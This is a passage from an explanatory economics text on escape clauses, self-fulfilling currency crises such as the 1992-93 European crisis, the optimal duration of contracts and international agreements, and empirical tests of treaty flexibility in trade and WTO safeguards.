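But $q$ and $m$ depend on $\pi^e$, so several values of $\pi^e$ may fit. In one of Obstfeld's numerical cases, $\lambda$ is 0.9, $\bar y$ is 1.5 per cent, and shocks range from −3 to 3 per cent, with smaller shocks more likely. The cost is high enough that the government devalues only when the pressure exceeds about 3.4 per cent. The table shows what the government does under different expectations.

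| Devaluation that wage-setters expect | Smallest shock that triggers a devaluation | Chance of a devaluation | Average devaluation that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.48% | 1.4% | 13.5% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 24% | 0.9% |
| 1.75% | 0.2% | 44.6% | 1.75% |
| 3% | −1.1% | 80% | 3.5% |
| 13.5% | any | 100% | 13.5% |

Obstfeld reports two self-fulfilling expectations, 0.48 and 1.75 per cent. The government, the shocks and the cost of devaluing are the same in both cases, but the government devalues more than three times as often when the expectation is 1.75 per cent.

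An expectation of 13.5 per cent is also self-fulfilling, but Obstfeld doesn't count it because the paper looks only for outcomes in which some shocks are too mild to trigger a devaluation. An expectation of 1.75 per cent is a tipping point. If people expect 1 per cent, they see an average of 0.9 per cent, and expectations that follow experience will fall back towards 0.48 per cent. If they expect 3 per cent, they see an average of 3.5 per cent, and expectations will rise until the government devalues in every period.

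Obstfeld compares each outcome with that of a government that could commit in advance to the best possible policy. The loss is how much larger the shocks would have to be to leave that government equally badly off, so a loss of 1.902 means 190 per cent larger. In each of the four cases below, the cost of devaluing is set at the level that supports the best outcome. The chance of a devaluation is in brackets.

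| $\lambda$ | $\bar y$ | Loss with a rigid peg | Loss if devaluing is free | Best outcome with the clause | Other outcomes at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75% | 0.414 | 0.323 | 0.256 (31%) | none |
| 0.9 | 0.75% | 2.162 | 4.895 | 1.365 (35%) | 1.504 (52%) |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 2.162 | 10.7 | 1.902 (13.5%) | 2.653 (44.6%) |
| 0.75 | 1.5% | 1.000 | 3.359 | 0.867 (13.3%) | 2.402 (83%), 3.291 (99%) |

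In every case, the best outcome with the clause is better than a rigid peg. But when $\bar y$ is 1.5 per cent, the same clause can also leave the country worse off than a rigid peg would. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the worst outcome is almost as bad as having no cost of devaluing. In both cases with $\lambda$ at 0.9, devaluing in every period is also self-fulfilling and produces the loss shown for free devaluation.

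Obstfeld concludes that the right cost of devaluing is necessary but not sufficient. Without a cost, a government would devalue whenever it liked. But the cost determines how much pressure the government will bear, and part of that pressure comes from what people expect.

### Can a higher cost rule out the bad outcomes?

Raising the cost of devaluing can sometimes leave only one self-fulfilling expectation, with little extra loss. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, a 10 per cent increase is enough. The government then devalues in about 9 per cent of periods, and the loss is about 0.88, compared with 0.867 in the best outcome. That small difference is worth accepting for protection against a self-fulfilling crisis.

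With $\lambda$ at 0.9 and the same $\bar y$, the cost would have to be about 12 times as high to rule out devaluation in every period. At that cost, the government would never devalue, even after the worst shock, so the clause would be useless. A government that gives in this readily has to choose between a rigid peg and a clause that works only as long as people trust it.

Negotiators would have trouble telling these situations apart. Obstfeld estimates $\lambda$ roughly by imagining a government that would accept unemployment 2 percentage points above its natural rate for three years to bring inflation down permanently from 1 per cent to zero. This behaviour implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.74 if $\bar y$ is zero, but about 0.5 if $\bar y$ is 1 per cent.

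### The general condition

The loop doesn't have to run through wages. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, describes a broad class of models with a single formula. Let $D$ be the gap between the exchange rate a government has promised and the one it would otherwise choose. Keeping the peg costs the government $(aD)^2$ if nobody expects a devaluation and $((a+b)D)^2$ if everybody does, usually because investors then demand higher interest rates. If abandoning the peg costs $C$, both expectations are self-fulfilling when

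$$(aD)^2 < C < \big((a+b)D\big)^2.$$

Suppose $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 2. The government's loss from keeping the peg is then 4 if people trust it and 9 if they don't, so if its loss from leaving is between 4 and 9, it will do whatever people expect. If $b$ were zero, this range would disappear, and expectations could not cause a crisis. An exit option is therefore dangerous when a party loses more by staying if others expect it to leave.

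The escape clause doesn't cause the crisis in Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, because political pressure there doesn't depend on what the trading partner expects. The problem also doesn't arise in Lohmann's model, where the central banker gives way by degrees and only one expected inflation rate is self-consistent. A real trade safeguard might have this problem, because exporters who expected one and rushed their goods in beforehand would add to the import surge that justifies it.

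### The European crisis of 1992–93

In the early 1990s, members of Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism kept their currencies within narrow bands. Britain and Italy dropped out on 16 September 1992, and after further attacks by speculators, the remaining members widened the bands in August 1993. Krugman's 1979 theory held that a peg collapses when speculators buy up the last of a government's foreign reserves. Obstfeld objects in *The Logic of Currency Crises* (1994) that European governments could borrow more reserves, and that they gave up because defending the peg had become too painful.

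Sweden had unilaterally tied its krona to a basket of European currencies. When speculators attacked the peg in September 1992, the central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500 per cent a year, and the peg survived. When they attacked again in November, the bank raised rates much less and let the krona float.

By then, keeping the peg would do Sweden more harm than before, and leaving it would do less. Unemployment averaged 5.3 per cent in 1992, up from 2.4 per cent over the previous ten years, and the budget had gone from surplus to a deficit of 7.1 per cent of national income. A high interest rate also hurt Sweden's troubled banks. Britain and Italy had already abandoned their promises, so Sweden had less to prove by keeping its promise.

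Obstfeld models a second loop, which runs through public debt. If investors expect a devaluation, they charge the government more interest. The debt grows, which increases the government's gain from devaluing, since a devaluation reduces the real value of debt in its own currency. This loop operates only if the government has to borrow at the higher rates, so a government with long-term debt and no immediate need for cash is safe from it.

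Borrowing in foreign currency can also break the loop, but only if the government borrows enough to cover all its immediate needs. Borrowing too little can make the bad outcome worse. These remedies reduce $b$ in Krugman's formula but do not change the penalty for exit.

The 1994 paper also has a version of the wage model in which the government is equally likely to face any shock within a range. Here too, the same cost of devaluing can lead to either of two outcomes. Expected devaluation is 1.23 per cent per period in the first. The paper prints 5.71 per cent for the second, although its own formula gives about 4.6 per cent.

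### Did the countries earn their crises?

Krugman agrees that governments weigh the pain of defending a peg against the cost of leaving it. But he thinks weak economic fundamentals, the underlying conditions that make a peg hard to keep, explain most attacks. He argues from theory that a peg can't survive until the last moment if people know it is doomed.

In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, suppose the cost of leaving is 9 and $D$ grows slowly and predictably. Even if nobody expected a devaluation, the government would leave when $D$ reached 3. Investors know this, so they expect a devaluation just before that date, which makes the government leave earlier. They can foresee that earlier exit too. Reasoning backwards, Krugman shows that the attack must come as soon as it can succeed, when $D$ reaches 2. A crisis is therefore certain at 2, rather than merely possible between 2 and 3.

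If the fundamentals may improve instead of deteriorating, a crisis is possible but not inevitable over part of that range. With an even chance of improvement or deterioration each period, that part runs from $D = 2$ to $D = 2.4$.

Krugman then looks at France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain. All were in recession with falling inflation, and lower interest rates would have helped them. Germany was borrowing heavily to pay for reunification, and its central bank kept interest rates high to prevent inflation. The other countries had to match those rates to keep their pegs. Many economists predicted trouble, and Krugman concludes that most countries that have currency crises bring them on themselves.

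Timothy Kehoe, in a comment published with Krugman's paper, shows that the backward reasoning depends on which expectations hurt the government. In Krugman's model, the government is hurt today if investors expect a devaluation tomorrow. In Obstfeld's wage model, it is hurt by what workers had expected for today, so even a certain devaluation tomorrow doesn't determine what happens now. If both kinds of expectation matter, worsening fundamentals narrow the range of possible crises without eliminating it.

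In his comment, Obstfeld says he never claimed that speculators could bring down every peg. Strong fundamentals usually protect a peg and very weak ones doom it, but in between, whether a crisis happens may depend on expectations. He adds that expectations can weaken the fundamentals by raising wages and debt. He also notes that the French, Belgian and Danish currencies lost little value over the following two years, although wider bands left them free to fall. That makes it hard to argue that a steady decline in fundamentals had made devaluation inevitable.

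Interest rates are hard for both sides to explain. A German investor who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 would have lost 0.12 per cent a year in marks, while mark deposits earned 9.73 per cent. Swedish interest rates had evidently not compensated investors for the risk of a fall in the krona.

Krugman suspects that investors were short-sighted, but admits that such investors couldn't do the backward reasoning his theory requires. A rare, sudden change in expectations would explain the surprise, as Obstfeld argues, but so would bad political news. The evidence shows that keeping their promises was already hurting the countries under attack, but it doesn't settle how many of these pegs would have survived without an attack.

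### When nobody is sure what the others know

Both men's models assume that people share the same information. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) drops that assumption. Each speculator sees the state of the economy with a small private error, then decides whether to bet against the currency. The government abandons the peg if enough of them do.

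In an invented example, a peg breaks if at least a share $s$ of speculators attack it. Attacking costs a speculator 1 and brings in 4 if the peg breaks. If everyone knows that $s$ is 0.5, the peg breaks when all speculators expect an attack and survives when none do, so either expectation is self-fulfilling.

Now let each speculator's estimate of $s$ be slightly off. Speculators who think the peg is about to collapse by itself will attack. Those with slightly higher estimates know that others may have lower ones, so they attack too, and the same reasoning applies to those with estimates slightly higher still. Speculators who think the peg is nearly unbreakable stay out, which discourages those with slightly lower estimates from attacking.

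The two chains of reasoning meet at the speculator who is indifferent. That person can't tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, and regards every share of attackers from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The chance that at least a share $s$ will attack is then $1-s$, so

$$4(1-s) = 1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s = 0.75.$$

The peg breaks if $s$ is below about 0.75 and holds if it is above, however small the errors are. If an attack cost 2, the dividing line would be 0.5. Fundamentals now determine the outcome, as in Krugman's account, but expectations can still break a peg that would otherwise last. With $s$ at 0.6, the peg falls even if everybody knows it would last without an attack.

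Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extend the result to a broader class of probability distributions and show that it still holds when speculators can react to irrelevant events. Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2000), in *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks*, take a middle position on crises that hit banks and currencies together. In their account, fundamentals determine whether a crisis will occur, but self-fulfilling beliefs still play a crucial role.

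Morris and Shin recommend prominent public announcements, so that everybody knows that everybody else has heard that the economy is sound. This works if the news is good enough to make an attack pointless. If the announcement is only that $s$ is 0.6, the peg could again either survive or collapse. That is better than certain collapse, but announcing that $s$ is 0.9 would expose a peg to an attack it would otherwise have escaped.

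### An escape clause that defeats the expectation

An escape clause can also remove bad outcomes. Christiano and Takahashi (2019), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, study a central bank that normally raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation. In their model, this rule alone doesn't prevent self-fulfilling inflation spirals, so they add an escape clause. If inflation leaves a set range, the bank drops the rule and controls the money supply to bring inflation back.

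Suppose a firm expects all other firms to raise their prices sharply. It foresees that the bank will respond with high interest rates now and low inflation later, causing a recession that will reduce the firm's costs. Its best response is to charge a low price. The other firms reason the same way, so the expected inflation doesn't happen and the bank never has to use the clause. By contrast, workers who obtain higher wages because they expect a devaluation benefit from having done so if it happens, since they would otherwise have lost purchasing power.

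John Cochrane argued in 2011 that such a clause works only by threatening something impossible. Christiano and Takahashi trace that conclusion to a model with fixed output, where the recession that deters the firms can't occur. They also reject a stricter version that Atkeson and colleagues proposed in 2010. It would trigger the clause at the slightest departure from the inflation target, so a few tiny pricing mistakes would set it off.

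Their result also depends on firms believing that the bank would cause a recession to stop inflation, even though by then it might prefer to tolerate the inflation.

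## How long should a commitment last before it is renegotiated?

An expiry date lets every party leave without penalty, but only on a day they all know in advance. Nobody has to claim an emergency to leave on that day, so nobody has a reason to lie about one. Until then, the parties are bound by the agreement. A short agreement can therefore partly replace an escape clause, but the parties must negotiate more often.

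### The basic formula

Suppose that circumstances drift after the parties sign, and nobody can predict in which direction. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the drift per year. After $t$ years, the gap between the agreed terms and those the parties would now choose has a variance of $s^2t$. If a gap costs $a$ times its square per year, the expected loss over a term of $T$ years is $as^2T^2/2$. Each negotiation costs $c$, so the average cost per year is

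$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{as^2T}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest at}\quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{as^2}}.$$

Doubling $s$ halves the best length, while doubling the cost of negotiating, $c$, lengthens it by only 41 per cent. If $c$ is 8 and both $a$ and $s$ are 1, the best length is four years, and the parties lose 4 per year, half on negotiating and half on outdated terms. They would lose 5 per year if the commitment lasted two or eight years, so the length doesn't need to be exact. If $c$ is close to zero, as it might be for software agents, the best length is too.

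### Wage contracts

Jo Anna Gray derived a formula of this kind for wage contracts in 1978. Knowles (2010), in *Discussion*, sets out the model. A contract fixes the wage and links it to the price level, and firms then decide how many people to employ. Shocks to productivity and to the money supply push output away from its full-employment level. If the parties choose the best possible link to prices, the length of the contract is proportional to

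$$\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{V_\alpha}+\frac{\eta^2}{V_\beta}\right)}.$$

$C$ is the cost of making a contract and $\lambda$ the weight on lost output. $V_\alpha$ and $V_\beta$ are the variances of the productivity and money shocks, and $\eta$ reflects how strongly wages affect the demand for labour.

Gray adds a link to prices, which is a simple contingent contract, to the basic formula. If only one kind of shock occurred, the right link would deal with it completely and the contract could last forever. With both kinds, the parties can't tell from a rise in prices which shock caused it, so errors build up. If the two terms in the brackets start out equal, the best length falls by at most 29 per cent however volatile the money supply becomes, because the link absorbs the rest of the effect.

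Leif Danziger argued in 1988 that uncertainty about productivity should instead lead to longer contracts, because workers who dislike risk would want them as insurance. Rich and Tracy (2000), in *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations*, tested Gray's and Danziger's theories on large American union contracts from 1970 to 1995. Contracts were shorter when either inflation uncertainty or real uncertainty was greater, as Gray predicted, although the inflation result held under only two of their three measures. The Canadian study that Knowles discusses found an effect of monetary uncertainty but none of real uncertainty.

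Neither study is a clean test of Gray's model, which assumes that wages are linked to prices in the best possible way. Only 34 per cent of the American contracts adjusted wages to the cost of living. Unions and firms also rounded the length. Of the contracts they renewed on time, 93 per cent lasted a whole number of years, give or take a month. The basic formula suggests that this rounding does them little harm.

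Dye (1985), in *Optimal Length of Labor Contracts*, re-examined Gray's theory and also considered contracts whose length isn't fixed in advance. The basic example shows what this can save. Suppose the parties can always see the gap and renegotiate as soon as it reaches a size $g$. Their average cost per year is then

$$\frac{cs^2}{g^2}+\frac{ag^2}{6}.$$

The parties do best to renegotiate when the gap reaches about 2.6. Agreements then last 6.9 years on average, and the cost falls from 4 to 2.3 per year because the parties no longer renegotiate terms that still suit them.

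*On the Duration of Agreements* (Harris and Holmstrom, 1987) offers a reason to choose a fixed date. In its model of a borrower and a lender, finding out how circumstances have changed is costly, and this cost can explain why contracts last several periods but not forever. A trigger requires the parties to keep watching the gap, whereas a fixed date lets them check it only occasionally.

### Investments that need protection

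An approaching renewal can discourage investment. A supplier that has built a plant for one customer may have no other use for it, so the customer can demand a lower price when the contract ends. A supplier that foresees this invests less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Guriev and Kvasov (2005), in *Contracting on Time*, work out how long a contract must be for a seller to invest the right amount. In their model, the seller can invest to lower its own costs and improve its service, and the buyer has all the bargaining power. A better supplier will appear at some unpredictable time, and the buyer and seller should then part. The seller invests too little if the contract is too short, and too much if it is too long, because a long contract still rewards the seller for savings made after the relationship should have ended.

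Let $D$ be the expected duration of the relationship and $R$ the buyer's benefit from a little more investment, divided by the seller's own saving. If discounting and wear are negligible, the best contract length is

$$T^* = (1+R)\,D.$$

If the relationship is expected to last four years and $R$ is 0.5, the contract should run for six years. The extra two years reward the seller for benefits that go to the buyer.

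A year later, only five years of protection remain, and the seller invests less. The parties would have to keep resetting the contract to six years, which is practical only if renegotiating is free. Guriev and Kvasov's alternative is an "evergreen" contract, which runs indefinitely but lets the buyer leave after giving notice. The best notice period is $RD$, or two years in the example.

The notice period delays exit, so when a better supplier appears, the buyer pays the seller to give up the remaining two years. Those years are worth more to the seller the more it has invested in cutting its costs, so the payment rises with the investment. A fixed exit fee would not. The scheme needs a court to enforce the contract, so it suits companies better than governments. Contracts for petroleum coke and aluminium look roughly like this, typically running for 8 to 20 years with notice periods of six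 months to two years.

In the basic formula, hold-up adds to the cost of each renewal. If the investment lost before each renewal costs the parties 24, on top of the 8 they spend on negotiating, the best term rises from four years to eight.

### Climate agreements

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, applies the same reasoning to climate agreements. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest less when talks are near. A series of short agreements can leave all of them worse off than no agreement. Harstad finds that commitments should be longer when hold-up is more costly and shorter when future conditions are more uncertain. Shorter agreements should also demand deeper cuts, to restore some of the incentive to invest. The Kyoto Protocol's two commitment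 periods lasted five and eight years, and countries update their pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years.

Governments can reduce the problem without lengthening the agreement by keeping the old limits in force until they agree on new ones. If those limits are strict, a country that has invested can tolerate them, so it bargains from a strong position. The governments then relax the limits to suit current conditions. Harstad points out that an observer could mistake this for a repeated failure to keep promises.

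Hold-up can also encourage countries to join an agreement. In a standard model, at most three countries join a climate agreement, because those that stay out still benefit from the others' cuts. In Battaglini and Harstad's (2016) *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, members choose how long the agreement lasts. If a country expected to join stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it. They invest little in the meantime, so the absent country gains less from their efforts.

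The number of countries this attracts depends on the technology. With a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members if the cost of adding clean technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. If it rises twice as steeply, the limit is four. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add that the effect disappears if countries can cheaply build some clean technology at short notice, because a short agreement then does them little harm.

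### A first term for learning

The basic formula assumes that new uncertainty keeps arising. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, considers uncertainty that experience can remove. In the model, two states know that an agreement will benefit them but not how it will divide the gains. They can sign a permanent agreement at once, or sign one for a fixed term, see how it works and then negotiate a permanent one.

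A trial term is worth more when the division of the gains is more uncertain, and less when other events obscure the agreement's effects. Suppose a state's uncertainty about its true annual gain has a variance of 4, and chance events add a variance of 4 to each year's result. By Bayes's rule, one year's experience removes half of the uncertainty about the true gain. If chance events add a variance of 12 instead, one year removes only a quarter, and the state needs three years to remove half.

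Koremenos applies the model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had no end date. America's European allies, worried about their security and their economies, insisted on a first term of 25 years. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. This fits the model, but a single treaty isn't enough to show that learning explains the choice. Koremenos later tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements.

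An agreement may also end because of what the parties learn. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that either side can leave at any time, in which disputes gradually reveal whom the terms favour. A side that learns the terms favour the other may leave rather than wait for a renegotiation.

Koremenos's model also leaves out changes in bargaining power. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts high exit costs. Such a state would prefer a short first term even if it had nothing to learn, and its partner would have reason to want a long one.

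### Commitments that end at random

Many promises last only until the person who made them is replaced. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank whose governor may be replaced in any quarter with a fixed probability. Each governor keeps their own promises, but a new governor drops the predecessor's plan and announces another. The public knows the probability and takes it into account. Schaumburg and Tambalotti call this quasi-commitment.

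After a shock raises inflation, the central bank promises a long but mild recession, which lowers expected inflation immediately. Once the shock has passed, the bank would rather end the recession early, and a new governor does so.

Even short-lived promises are valuable. If plans last six quarters on average, the bank achieves 75 per cent of the gain from a permanent commitment, and if they last 14 quarters, it achieves 90 per cent. These figures assume that the bank gives output very little weight in its objective. If it gives equal weight to output and inflation, plans must last 19 quarters on average to achieve 75 per cent of the gain, although eight quarters are still enough for half.

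When nobody can enforce an agreement, a random end has an advantage over a fixed one. In the earlier tariff example, each country could gain 3 by cheating and valued future cooperation at 6. If both knew which period would be the last, they would cheat in it. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start. If the agreement instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each period, future cooperation is still worth about 4.2, so both countries keep their promises. They would do so for any chance up to 20 per cent. A self-enforcing agreement with an expiry date therefore works only if the parties expect to renew it.

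But a random end works poorly when there is drift, because it sometimes comes while the terms still fit and sometimes long after they have stopped fitting. In the basic example, the best average length is 2.8 years, which gives a cost of 5.7 per year, compared with a cost of 4 per year for a fixed term.

### Waiting before committing

A party can also stay flexible by not signing yet, as governments sometimes do in Haubrich and Ritter's model of monetary rules. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. In their example, a government without a rule puts off adopting one in 30 per cent of years, and in 35 per cent if the variance of shocks is 10 per cent higher. Long delays remain rare because each year brings a new, unrelated shock. The higher variance raises the chance of waiting five years from about 0.25 to 0.55 per cent.

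In this example, making exit easier hardly leads governments to commit sooner, because a government considering a rule thinks it will probably never want to abandon it. The cost of adopting the rule matters more, and if that cost is high enough, the government never commits. This counts against very short agreements, because the parties bear the cost of committing each time they renew.

### Expiry or a paid exit?

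An escape clause suspends a promise but doesn't rewrite it, which is a weakness when circumstances drift. Suppose the parties in the basic example never renegotiate, but the party that bears the loss from outdated terms can suspend its promise for a year by paying its partner 10, which equals the harm the suspension does to the partner. After ten years, keeping the promise costs that party 10 per year on average. It suspends the promise more and more often, and the joint loss climbs towards 10 per year. Renegotiating every four years costs only 4 per year.

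An escape clause handles sudden, temporary shocks better than expiry dates do. Suppose that in one year out of ten, keeping the promise would cost a party an extra 30. If it pays 10 to suspend the promise, the two sides together save 20, or 2 per year on average. To get the same relief from expiry dates, they would have to negotiate every year. That would save at most 2 per year but raise the yearly cost of negotiation and drift from 4 to 8.5.

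A sudden change that turns out to be permanent calls for both an escape clause and renegotiation. With four-year terms, such a change comes two years before the next renewal on average. In the example, keeping the promise until then would lead to a loss of 60, and suspending it would lead to a loss of 20. The escape clause limits the loss until the parties can negotiate new terms.

The parties could also let either side reopen the terms at any time, for a price. *Contract Renewal Under Uncertainty* (Andersen and Christensen, 1997) models a buyer and a seller who can each do this when the market price moves. Suppose they can reopen the contract only once, and doing so costs each side 5 per cent of the value of the new payments. With a 10 per cent discount rate and market prices that vary by about 20 per cent a year, the model's equations imply that the seller waits until the market price is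 about 16 per cent above the contract price, and the buyer waits until it is about 13 per cent below. If prices were certain not to move again, either side would reopen the contract at a difference of about 5 per cent.

A party with such a right therefore uses it only after large movements, whether slow or sudden. But reopening the contract costs both sides money, and Andersen and Christensen find that the parties do it too readily because each considers only its own expense. A fee payable to the other side would make them wait longer.

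## Do real agreements look the way the models predict?

The models predict that governments facing more uncertainty will write more exits into their agreements, that governments with an exit will promise more, and that using an exit will be costly. Political scientists have tested all three predictions against real treaties. They have found good support for the one about uncertainty, though the evidence mostly concerns expiry dates, not the escape clauses in the trade models.

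### Does uncertainty bring more flexibility?

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, conjecture that agreements will be more flexible when states are less sure how future events will change their gains from cooperating. They also expect more flexibility where states disagree over how to divide the gains, and less where there are many members, because large groups find it harder to renegotiate. For example, the forty or so countries in a commodity agreement renegotiate it much less often than the G-7 countries renegotiate their monetary agreements.

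These conjectures are hard to refute because "flexibility" covers expiry dates, renegotiation and escape clauses. Koremenos and colleagues add that a large group may replace renegotiation with an escape clause and a central body to monitor its use. A large treaty that did this could count as evidence for or against the conjecture about the number of members.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the conjecture about uncertainty on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to set an end date when uncertainty was high and when they were more risk-averse, and less likely when this flexibility was more costly.

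A later sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 also supports the conjecture. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), one set of coders judged the problems the parties faced, and a separate set recorded the terms. The first set rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change the division of the gains, or if it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice. They rated it as high for 60 per cent of the agreements.

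*(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports that more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. But the two groups differ in many ways besides uncertainty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of uncertainty.

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) reports that the coders also answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's design. With that many features, about 25 would appear linked to uncertainty by chance alone at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But Koremenos derived the prediction about end dates from a formal model, so that match is less likely to have arisen by chance.

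It is harder to rule out that hindsight affected the coding. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let them all sign, and by 1983 Brazil's share of the quota had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. A coder who knows about this shift may rate the original uncertainty higher. The case also fits the conjecture about dividing the gains as well as it fits the one about uncertainty.

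Escape clauses are much rarer than end dates. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 per cent of the agreements let a party withdraw but only 19 per cent, or about 44 agreements, have an escape clause. *(Re)discovering the continent* argues that these devices solve different problems and so aren't substitutes. If so, the result for end dates only weakly supports Rosendorff and Milner's prediction about escape clauses. Their model is also about tariffs, while the economic agreements in the sample came from the treaty series' categories for agricultural commodities, finance, investment and monetary matters.

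### The agreements nobody signed

The sample contains only agreements that governments concluded, and this selection alone could create the pattern. Suppose 100 possible agreements involve little uncertainty and another 100 involve a lot. In each group, half of the negotiators happen to use a template with an end date. If states facing high uncertainty refuse to sign without an end date, governments conclude all 100 agreements in the first group but only 50 in the second. End dates then appear in half of the low-uncertainty agreements and all of the high-uncertainty ones, even though no negotiator adapted the terms to the circumstances.

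Uncertainty still causes the pattern in this example, but by preventing agreements. A different text might have saved the 50 missing treaties.

In *When Win-Sets Turn Volatile*, Biffi and Winkler find evidence of such a filter in preferential trade agreements, which lower barriers only between their members. Governments signed about 28 of these a year from 1990 to 2004, but only about 16 a year from 2005 to 2020. After controlling for political and economic factors, they find that governments are less likely to sign when conditions at home are unsettled. The agreements that governments do sign at such times tend to include more ways to review the terms, such as consultation bodies.

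So the available flexibility doesn't fully reassure governments that can't predict their own voters. Causation could also run the other way, since a bitter dispute over a trade deal can unsettle domestic politics. The finding about review arrangements applies only to the agreements that got through the filter. These arrangements let the parties adapt the terms together, whereas an escape clause lets one party act alone.

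The design of escape clauses may depend as much on who gains from them as on uncertainty. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, analysed the design of 330 trade agreements since 1960. Firms that compete with imports want escape clauses, while exporters fear retaliation and the loss of foreign customers. Kucik finds that the balance between the two groups strongly predicts how tightly an agreement restricts the use of escape clauses.

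Turkey's 1998 agreements with Slovakia and Hungary illustrate the argument. Both abolished industrial tariffs within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all five of the most common escape clauses, but the Hungarian one restricted only two. Hungarian industry faced $64 million of net imports from Turkey, compared with $20 million for Slovak industry, so it had more reason to want a way out.

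However, Kucik's measure is based on the text of each agreement. Turkey and Hungary both belonged to the WTO, so WTO rules still applied to the exits their own agreement left out. The difference between the two agreements was probably smaller in practice than on paper.

### Do governments with an exit promise more?

A government can use antidumping duties, the main escape clause in world trade, only if it has a domestic law for imposing them. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, use this requirement to test whether having an escape clause leads governments to promise more.

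Simply comparing countries with and without an antidumping law would be misleading. *What Explains the Proliferation of Antidumping Laws?* (Vandenbussche and Zanardi, 2007) counts 36 countries with such a law in 1980 and 97 in 2003. Many of the countries that adopted one in that period were developing countries that were opening their markets anyway.

Suppose 40 out of 100 governments are reformers, which cut tariffs by 10 percentage points with or without an antidumping law, and the other 60 cut them by 2. If 30 of the reformers and 10 of the others pass such a law, governments with the law cut tariffs by 8 points on average and those without it by 3.3. The law appears to add 4.7 points to the cut, although it has no effect.

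Kucik and Reinhardt therefore model both how states come to have an antidumping law and what they promise. Once this is accounted for, states with the law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accept tighter limits on their tariffs and charge lower tariffs. States that joined were also more likely to adopt the law, so the influence runs in both directions. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how much more these states promised.

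The correction's reliability depends on its assumptions. Ideally, it would use a factor that leads a government to pass the law but doesn't affect its tariffs in any other way. Such factors are hard to find. For example, foreign antidumping duties might prompt a country to pass its own law, but they might also make it less supportive of free trade.

A market may also have opened less than its lower tariffs suggest. Kucik's dissertation describes critics who think governments replace tariffs with less visible barriers. If a country cuts its tariff from 10 to 6 per cent but adds antidumping duties of 40 per cent on a tenth of its imports, the average charge is still 10 per cent.

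Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that exit has to be expensive, because governments that use antidumping duties don't owe compensation.

### Does exit have to cost anything?

In *Seeking Escape* (2009), Krzysztof Pelc disputes the idea that escape clauses need a price to prevent abuse. He found that governments using the GATT escape clause commonly paid compensation in the 1950s but then abandoned the practice. If payment had been the only thing preventing abuse, they should then have started using the clause all the time. Pelc argues that the duty to justify an exception limits abuse instead.

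Deterrence may not have been the main purpose of compensation. *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973), a U.S. executive branch study published by the Senate Finance Committee, presents compensation and retaliation as ways to restore the balance of concessions after one country has upset it.

The WTO's 1995 rules made compensation easier to avoid. Bown (2002) observes that this should have made safeguards more popular, but governments adopted only 20 in the first five years. That is 4 a year, compared with about 3 under GATT by Rosendorff and Milner's count. Governments imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997.

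These figures support Pelc, because governments did not rush to use safeguards when the reform made them easier to use in one respect. But the same reform added waiting periods and stronger dispute panels, which made safeguards harder to use in other respects. Compensation under GATT may also have changed form instead of disappearing, since voluntary export restraints effectively paid foreign firms.

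A broader reply is that requiring justification and limiting reuse also make escape costly. An investigation takes time and money, and a waiting period stops a state from using the clause again until it ends. Pelc himself later argued in *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) that flexibility is costly both to obtain and to use.

Having to justify an exception may also require political concessions. According to *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022), industries that want protection often ally with groups that have other aims, such as protecting the environment or public health. An industry that needs such an ally to qualify for an exception may have to accept a policy that also suits the ally.

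If everything that discourages exit counts as a cost, this reply makes the claim that exit must be costly true by definition. A narrower claim is that even a government in a real emergency has to give something up to exit.

In the earlier trade example, a flat price had to be at least 3 to deter exits in ordinary years, and a government in a crisis had to pay it too. Suppose instead that proving an emergency costs 0.5 for a government with good evidence and 3.5 for one that has to manufacture it. This deters false claims, while an honest government loses only 0.5. Requiring this kind of justification supports Pelc's view. A waiting period is closer to a true price because it burdens honest and dishonest governments alike.

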